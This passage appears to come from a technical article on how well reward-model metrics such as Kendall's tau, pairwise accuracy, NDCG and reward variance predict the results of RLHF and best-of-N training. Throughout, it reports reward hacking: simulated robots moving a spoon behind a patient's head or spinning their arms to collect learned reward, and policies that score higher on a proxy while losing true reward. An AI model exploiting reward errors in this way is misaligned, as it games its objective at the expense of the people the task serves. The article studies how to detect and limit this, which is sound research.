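
Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π/π_base − 1 over the new policy's responses. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes 999 to this average, but only 6.9 to the KL divergence, so χ² is much more sensitive to behavior that used to be rare.

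The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised gold reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the gold reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked which true reward would be worst for a given policy, among all those with the same correlation. Solving for it gives

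gold gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

This is the exact worst case, so no stronger guarantee follows from the correlation, the proxy gain and χ² alone. The first term is the result we would expect if the proxy's errors were harmless noise, and the second is the most that a badly placed error could subtract from it.

For best-of-N, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). If the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the formula gives the following gains, in standard deviations of the gold reward.

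| N | r = 0.9, harmless noise | r = 0.9, guaranteed | r = 0.6, harmless noise | r = 0.6, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 16 | 1.59 | 0.70 | 1.06 | −0.57 |
| 100 | 2.26 | −0.60 | 1.50 | −3.74 |

The best judge in Landesberg's smaller test had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, and at that correlation the guaranteed gain turns negative before N = 16. The correlation therefore cannot rule out that best-of-16 would do harm with this judge, though it doesn't show that it would.

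The definition also takes the correlation over every combination of state and action, which for a chatbot means pooling the responses to all prompts. In the earlier example of two prompts, the proxy ranked both pairs of responses in the wrong order, yet the pooled correlation was 0.98. A policy that starts by choosing at random and learns to follow the proxy loses half a point of gold reward on average, which is exactly the loss given by the worst-case formula.

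The guarantee has other conditions:

- The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there. A language model gives every response some probability, so it meets this condition formally, but χ² can become enormous.
- The correlation must hold over everything the base policy might write. An estimate from 1,000 responses will be too high if it misses a rare disaster.
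- The bound may be of no use for finding improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1 there are cases in which some policy would raise both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

Both theorems concern the Pearson correlation, and one can't simply substitute tau for it. In the opening example with a disastrous response, tau was 0.96 but the Pearson correlation was 0.09, and at that value the theorems guarantee almost nothing.

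A low average error on the reference policy's responses is no safer in practice than a high correlation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the gold reward lost by optimising the proxy is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the proxy on those responses. But the constant can be as large as 22,000 if rewards lie between −5 and 5, the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1. The error would then have to be below 0.00005 points to guarantee a loss of less than one point.

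### Accurate rewards that trained bad robots

Failures similar to these worst cases have occurred with learned rewards in simulated robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between recordings of a robot's behavior, using a known true reward to label them without error. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

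| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Without ties, these accuracies correspond to taus of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86. The failing policies received higher learned rewards than the successful ones (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task), so poor optimisation did not cause the failures.

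In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two match while the spoon is in front, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with success in the recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

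Tien and colleagues also used EPIC to measure how the agreement changed. EPIC is a distance based on the Pearson correlation between two rewards after removing certain differences that cannot affect which policy is best. A distance D corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2D². On the distribution used for reward learning, a large reward model was slightly closer to the true reward than a small one, with distances equivalent to correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. On the states visited during policy training, the large model was further from the true reward, with a correlation of about 0.00 compared with about 0.28 for the small model.

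In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, reward models trained on more data did not have this fault. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. High accuracy was most misleading when the reward model could use a feature that happened to correlate with success in the recordings.

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, computed tau itself. They learned rewards from videos of three simulated robots with different bodies trying to push three blocks into a goal zone, then used those rewards to train a fourth robot. Many of the videos showed failed attempts. To test each reward, they compared its ranking of 400 recordings of the fourth robot with the true ranking.

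Two of the methods, a classifier that recognised finished tasks and XIRL, had a tau of 0.61 but trained poor policies. XIRL learned by matching the stages of different videos, and its policy never got a block near the goal zone. A variant called XIRL-Buckets first sorted the videos by quality and matched only those in the same group. Its tau was only 0.52, but it trained a far better policy.

A reward that ranks complete attempts fairly well can still direct the robot to the wrong states. XIRL, for example, assumes that every video ends in success, so it learned to give high rewards to final states even when the attempt had failed. Tau compared the total rewards of whole recordings, but the robot learns from the reward at each step.

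Tau was of some use in this experiment. The method with the highest tau, 0.80, learned directly from preferences and trained the best policy of those that used the mixed-quality videos. The results show that a higher tau can go with a worse policy, but six methods on one task are too few to show how often this happens.

### Staying close to the reference policy

The formulas suggest keeping the policy near the reference policy, so that χ² is small and little can go wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, three simulations like those Pan and colleagues used, and a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. The KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation, while the χ² penalty also accounts for which situations they end up in.

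| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

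Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy, even though all five proxies were positively correlated with the true reward. The χ² penalty prevented this in every case, but the share of the possible improvement it achieved ranged from 11% on the pandemic task to 86% on blood glucose. A penalty can stop the policy from exploiting an error, but it also keeps the policy away from good behavior that the base policy rarely shows.

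The blood glucose task shows why the KL penalty can fail. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. The choice between KL and χ² mattered little for the language model, where the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

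These results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not know. Liu and colleagues chose their settings using the worst-case reward instead. Their policies did better than Laidlaw's method in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. But they excluded from this evaluation any recordings in which a policy reached situations unknown to the reference policy, where the theory places no limit on the harm.

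Both methods use a second network to estimate how unusual the policy's behavior has become, and this network can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's original method trained it too little, so the policy still reached unfamiliar situations. A similar penalty did worse in Tien and colleagues' experiments. They trained their network once in advance and never updated it, and the robot learned to exploit the network's errors as well as those of the reward model.

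### Measuring again on fresh samples

The other remedy is to move in small steps and remeasure the correlation after each one. Best-of-16, for example, is equivalent to four rounds of best-of-2, where each round chooses between winners of the previous one. If the correlation is 0.6 but measured only at the start, the worst case for best-of-16 is a loss of 0.57 standard deviations. If the correlation is still 0.6 when remeasured before every round, each round is guaranteed to gain more than 0.2 standard deviations of the gold reward among its own candidates.

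This requires four sets of gold labels instead of one, and the correlation may not stay at 0.6. If it fell, that would at least be a reason to stop. But an error shows up in new samples only once the policy makes it often enough. In the example where 1% of responses are bad, the first round of best-of-2 raises that share to just 2%.

Updating the reward model with new labels does not always solve the problem either. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten recordings from the latest policy, labelled comparisons among them and with older recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

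Even a freshly computed correlation can be high when the policy is bad. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on labels with some random mistakes, and the resulting policies did much worse when the inputs included irrelevant features. On the states visited during policy training, the EPIC distances imply that these reward models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with 0.97 for those trained on clean labels.

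## Which measures find the errors that matter?

If a reward model ranks the worst of 100 responses first in an otherwise correct ranking, tau is 0.96. Tau is the same if it instead ranks the best response last, but only the first error makes best-of-100 select the worst response. Search engine users seldom look past the first few results, so search researchers have developed statistics that give the top of a ranking more weight, and these also suit best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, the harm from an error also depends on how far apart the scores are and how likely the policy is to write each response.

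### Weighting the top of the ranking

Three statistics of this kind are common.

- Weighted tau gives each pair its own weight. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favors hyperbolic weights, under which the response at rank k counts 1/k. In the additive version, a pair's weight is the sum for its two responses.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced, compares the top d items of both rankings at every depth d. It equals (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × (share of the top d in common), and a smaller p puts more weight on the top.
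- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) adds up the gold rewards in the proxy's order, dividing the reward at rank k by log₂(k + 1). It then divides the total by the total for the perfect order.

The table applies them to the 100 responses, with gold rewards running from 99 for the best to 0 for the worst.

| Statistic | Worst ranked first | Best ranked last | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
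| Kendall's tau | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Weighted tau, weights from proxy ranks | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Weighted tau, weights from gold ranks | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| NDCG | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| Gold reward of the proxy's top choice, as a share of the maximum | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Exchanging the proxy and gold rankings turns one mistake into the other, so any statistic that treats the two rankings alike gives both mistakes the same value. RBO does this, as does weighted tau when the weights from the two rankings are averaged. To detect the harmful mistake, a statistic has to take its weights from the proxy's ranking, because best-of-N picks whatever the proxy ranks first.

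The form of the weights matters too. With logarithmic weights taken from the proxy's ranks, weighted tau for the harmful mistake is 0.89 instead of 0.60. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* warns that logarithmic weights may add little to ordinary tau, while quadratic weights depart too far from it. RBO falls from 0.74 to 0.31 if p is 0.5. NDCG separates the two mistakes, but a score of 0.94 is much weaker than it sounds, because a random order scores 0.84.

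For best-of-N, directly measuring the gold reward of the proxy's top choice is simpler. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a best-of-five statistic of this type predicted results no better than tau did, probably because their randomly flipped labels rarely produced errors concentrated at the top of the ranking.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these statistics can differ on the same data. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. The paper ranks six reward models by their accuracy on the benchmark, and again by the results of using each one to improve a small policy. A larger language model, given each user's criteria, judged those results. The table compares the two rankings, and does the same for an older benchmark built from Chatbot Arena data.

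| Benchmark and method | NDCG | RBO | Weighted tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, best-of-16 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| New benchmark, PPO | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Older benchmark, best-of-16 | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Older benchmark, PPO | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.15 | 0.03 |

The new benchmark does better than the older one on every statistic, but how well it seems to predict results depends on the statistic used. Ma and colleagues call it a faithful predictor, which fits its NDCG of 0.92 but not its rho of 0.26. With six reward models, about a third of random orderings would have a rho at least that high. The older benchmark has an NDCG of 0.66 despite a rho near zero, which again shows that NDCG can be high even when a ranking has little predictive value.

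### Scores that barely differ

None of these statistics uses the size of the gaps between proxy scores. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO depend on the size of those gaps, because they adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward most steeply. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a reward model with perfect accuracy can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's likely responses almost the same score.

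The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of y is π(y)A(y), where A(y) is the response's advantage over the policy's average reward. The squared length of the whole gradient is then

Σ π(y)² A(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) A(y)²

The right-hand side is the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the policy. If this variance is close to zero, the gradient is too, however well the reward model ranks the responses.

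A small gradient at the start might grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small when the variance is low. They prove that raising the average of any reward, proxy or gold, by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. For policies with one logit per response, they prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that misranks nearly every pair. The inaccurate model can make training fast by scoring a single good response far above everything else.

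Best-of-N ignores the gaps between scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The effect on GRPO is less clear. GRPO usually rescales the advantages for each prompt, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage of the scores, but *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) cites experiments by Razin and colleagues in which low variance slowed GRPO too.

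In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used another reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

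| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

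Training on the reward with shrunken gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy beat training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

Across the six proxies, the Pearson correlation with the gain in gold reward after one pass was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But the five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. The evidence for variance comes from the sixth proxy, which the researchers built to have low variance. The table is better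 evidence for testing accuracy on the policy's own responses, because the trained proxy that is most accurate on UltraFeedback responses is the least accurate on the policy's.

High variance does not guarantee quality either, since a reward made of random numbers would also have high variance. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward every time, but not the largest gain in gold reward, because its accuracy was low. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy.

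Reward variance requires no gold labels, so computing it alongside tau takes little extra work. Some training methods already use it to choose prompts. According to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), they either drop prompts that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails, or sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The same gradient shows which individual errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, follow each response's logit during training. With one logit per response,

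rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × A(y)

A response gains when its proxy reward is above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. In a more general version, each response has a feature vector φ(y), and training on one response also moves similar ones:

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The sum runs over all other responses z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, which measures their similarity.

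One of the paper's examples has five responses with unrelated features. The table gives each logit's initial rate of change when training on the gold reward, and when training instead on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1.

| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Rate, gold reward | Rate, faulty proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
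| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the gold reward, the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy generates it ten times as often. The probability of the best response falls at first, and training stalls with the policy generating mostly the mediocre one. Under the faulty proxy, only the best response's logit grows. The proxy's accuracy is just 57%, because it fails to separate three of the seven pairs that the gold reward orders, yet training on it reaches the best response sooner.

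Shang and colleagues sort reward errors into five types on this basis.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is initially more likely than the best one | Harmful: training can stall around it |
| A wrong score is below the initial policy's average proxy reward | Usually benign, unless the response is the best one |
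| A wrong score goes to a response the initial policy almost never writes | Benign |
| A mediocre response gets a low score and is initially more likely than the best one | Can be beneficial |

Their main theorem concerns the last type. Let q be the best response's initial probability. When q is small enough, training on the gold reward takes time of at least order q^(−14/13), while training on the faulty proxy takes at most order 1/q. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as q shrinks, but only as q^(−1/13), so q would have to fall by a factor of 10¹³ to raise the ratio tenfold.

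The analysis assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. The main theorem also assumes that responses have unrelated features, which is unrealistic for text. In another case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the best and mediocre responses are so similar that a low score for the mediocre one also holds back the best one, and the policy never gets close to the optimum. An error that helps in the simple case can therefore hurt in a real network.

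Their experiments with partial credit partly fit the theory. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, one much easier than the other. With half a point for each instruction, the policy could learn only the easier one. With a reward only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked well despite a large difference in difficulty.

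### Do errors on improbable responses matter?

Conflict scores such as PACS flag an improbable response with a high reward as a danger sign. Shang and colleagues expect a wrong reward on such a response to have almost no effect. The length of training explains much of this disagreement.

Their guarantee applies when the proxy and gold rewards differ only on some set of responses Z, by at most Δ. Training one policy on each reward for a time T keeps the two policies within ε of each other, meaning that the probabilities they give to any group of responses differ by at most ε, if

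π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

Here π₀(Z) is the initial probability of writing any response in Z, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. T is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps.

The exponential makes this condition very strict. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the initial probability must be below about 5 in 10 million for T = 1, and below 2 in 10²⁴ for T = 5. In the five-response example, the best response's logit rises at 0.095 per unit of time under the faulty proxy, so the policy has barely changed by T = 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful protection in a run long enough to change the policy much.

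The bound is pessimistic, and the logit equation gives a better estimate of the delay. Suppose a flawed response has probability q and scores g higher in proxy reward than all the others, which score the same. With one logit per response, its probability initially grows at about q²g, so it dominates after a time of roughly 1/(qg). If g is 1, that time is about 100 when q is 1 in 100 and about 10,000 when q is 1 in 10,000. A low probability delays the harm but does not prevent it, and in the earlier KL-penalised example, a flaw this rare grew to affect 69% of responses.

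"Improbable" also has different meanings in the two approaches. Almost any specific 100-token response is extremely improbable, but Z is a set of responses, and a set such as "overlong answers" may be quite likely. Training on one such answer also makes the others more likely, because similar responses share features. The conflict method scores eight responses that the policy has just written. A kind of response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in fewer than one in 1,000 of these groups of eight, so most of the responses the method flags are not rare in the theorem's sense. The theorem is a stronger objection to SEAM's use of adversarially generated answers, which the policy might never write.

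PACS also flags likely responses with low rewards. Under the logit equation, a wrongly low reward matters mainly when the response is one of the best available, so a score that counted only unexpectedly high rewards might need fewer labels.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use their categories to adjust pairwise accuracy. Ordinary accuracy requires the rejected response to score below the preferred one, r(y_l) < r(y_w). Harm-aware accuracy requires only that

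r(y_l) < max{r(y_w), r̄}

where r̄ is the average proxy reward of responses sampled from the initial policy. It thus forgives a misranked pair if the rejected response scores below that average, because training will probably not make that response more likely. The cost is a few sampled responses per prompt, with no extra gold labels. One weakness is that it also forgives pairs in which an excellent response scores below average, and there the policy will learn to avoid a response it should write.

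A weighted version multiplies each pair's contribution by π(y)^(1/length) for both responses, so that errors on improbable responses count less.

To test these measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used a separate reward model as the gold standard. Their published results give these Spearman correlations between each measure and the gain in gold reward.

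| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The adjustment helped for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the others. For Qwen, it changed no reward model's accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points, presumably because the base model's own answers scored so low that the average rarely had an effect. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and none of these correlations does. Shang and colleagues describe robust evaluation of reward models as an open problem.

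The measures were also noisy. Accuracy ranged only from 77.8% to 86.4%, and each figure had a standard error of nearly two percentage points because it came from 500 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was an even worse predictor, correlating negatively with results.

Both measures missed the harm done by one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward. Its accuracy of 82.8% was the sixth highest of the 13, but training with it lowered the gold reward of Llama 1B by 1.95 points, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Its harm-aware accuracy for Llama 1B was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that did no damage. Internlm2-1_8b-reward also damaged Qwen but gave OLMo the largest gain of all.

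Weighting by probability did not consistently help, so Shang and colleagues infer that errors on improbable responses were not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly. But their weights hardly distinguish likely from unlikely responses. If two 100-token responses have log-likelihoods of −22 and −60, the first is more than 10¹⁶ times as likely as the second, yet their length-normalised probabilities are 0.80 and 0.55.

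### Checking for particular weaknesses

Instead of reweighting every pair, one can look where serious errors are likely. The simplest check is to compute tau or accuracy separately for each prompt category and report the lowest value, since Frick and colleagues found that scores in the weakest categories predicted results best.

Using the minimum tau across categories requires enough gold labels in every category, and the minimum is biased downwards. If ten categories have the same true tau and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the lowest estimate will be about 0.05 too low on average. The choice of reward model can also depend on noise. In *Personalized RewardBench*, internlm2-7b-reward had accuracies of 66.0%, 71.7% and 75.0% in three subject areas, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had 66.6%, 67.0% and 71.9%. The first model's average is more than two points higher, but the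 second's minimum is 0.6 points higher, well within the margin of error of about 3.4 points for each. The minimum also misses any weakness that is spread across the chosen categories rather than concentrated in one.

Looking at the lower tail of the per-prompt taus avoids having to choose categories. One can read the 5% of prompts with the lowest taus for a common theme. Many will have low values by chance, so the next step is to sample new responses to those prompts and compute tau again. The new average will return to about the overall level if the low values were noise, and stay low if the reward model misranks responses to those prompts. For 1,000 prompts with eight responses each, rechecking the worst 50 adds 400 gold labels to the original 8,000.

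The tail does not reveal a flaw that affects all prompts about equally, such as a general preference for long answers. It may also miss errors on rare responses. If 1% of responses to every prompt are bad ones that the proxy overrates, 92% of prompts will have none of these among their eight samples.

A flaw that affects every prompt can still show up as a correlation between the reward and a suspect feature. *ODIN* used this correlation to find and reduce a length bias. Its reward model has two output layers, trained so that their sum predicts people's choices. An extra term in the loss pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Only the second output serves as the reward. The training penalised Pearson correlation, but Kendall's tau with length also fell almost to zero. At similar response lengths, both GPT-4 and human raters preferred the resulting policies to ones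 trained with the standard reward model.

*ODIN*'s reward model still favored longer responses, although its reported tau with length was only 0.008. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer of two responses, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Since people chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, the reward model must have scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the standard model. Within pairs, a rate of 73% corresponds to a tau of 0.46. The reported tau was probably pooled across prompts, where differences between prompts can cancel a preference that exists within each one. The feature correlation should therefore be computed within prompts and compared with the gold preferences' own correlation with the feature, which is 0.32 here.

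Length is easy to measure, but features such as politeness or eloquence need a labeller. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs of helpful and harmless responses, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward, holding the prompt and the other features constant. Being harmless added 2.09 points and being eloquent added 0.81, on a scale where rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2. An eloquent but unhelpful answer could therefore gain reward. This method can test many features at once, but only those that were labelled, and it cannot prove that a feature causes the higher score.

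The reward model in that study misranked 26% of the pairs, but some of those pairs may have the wrong human label. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model misranked both times. Anyone who finds a cluster of low taus should therefore check some of the gold labels before retraining the reward model on them.
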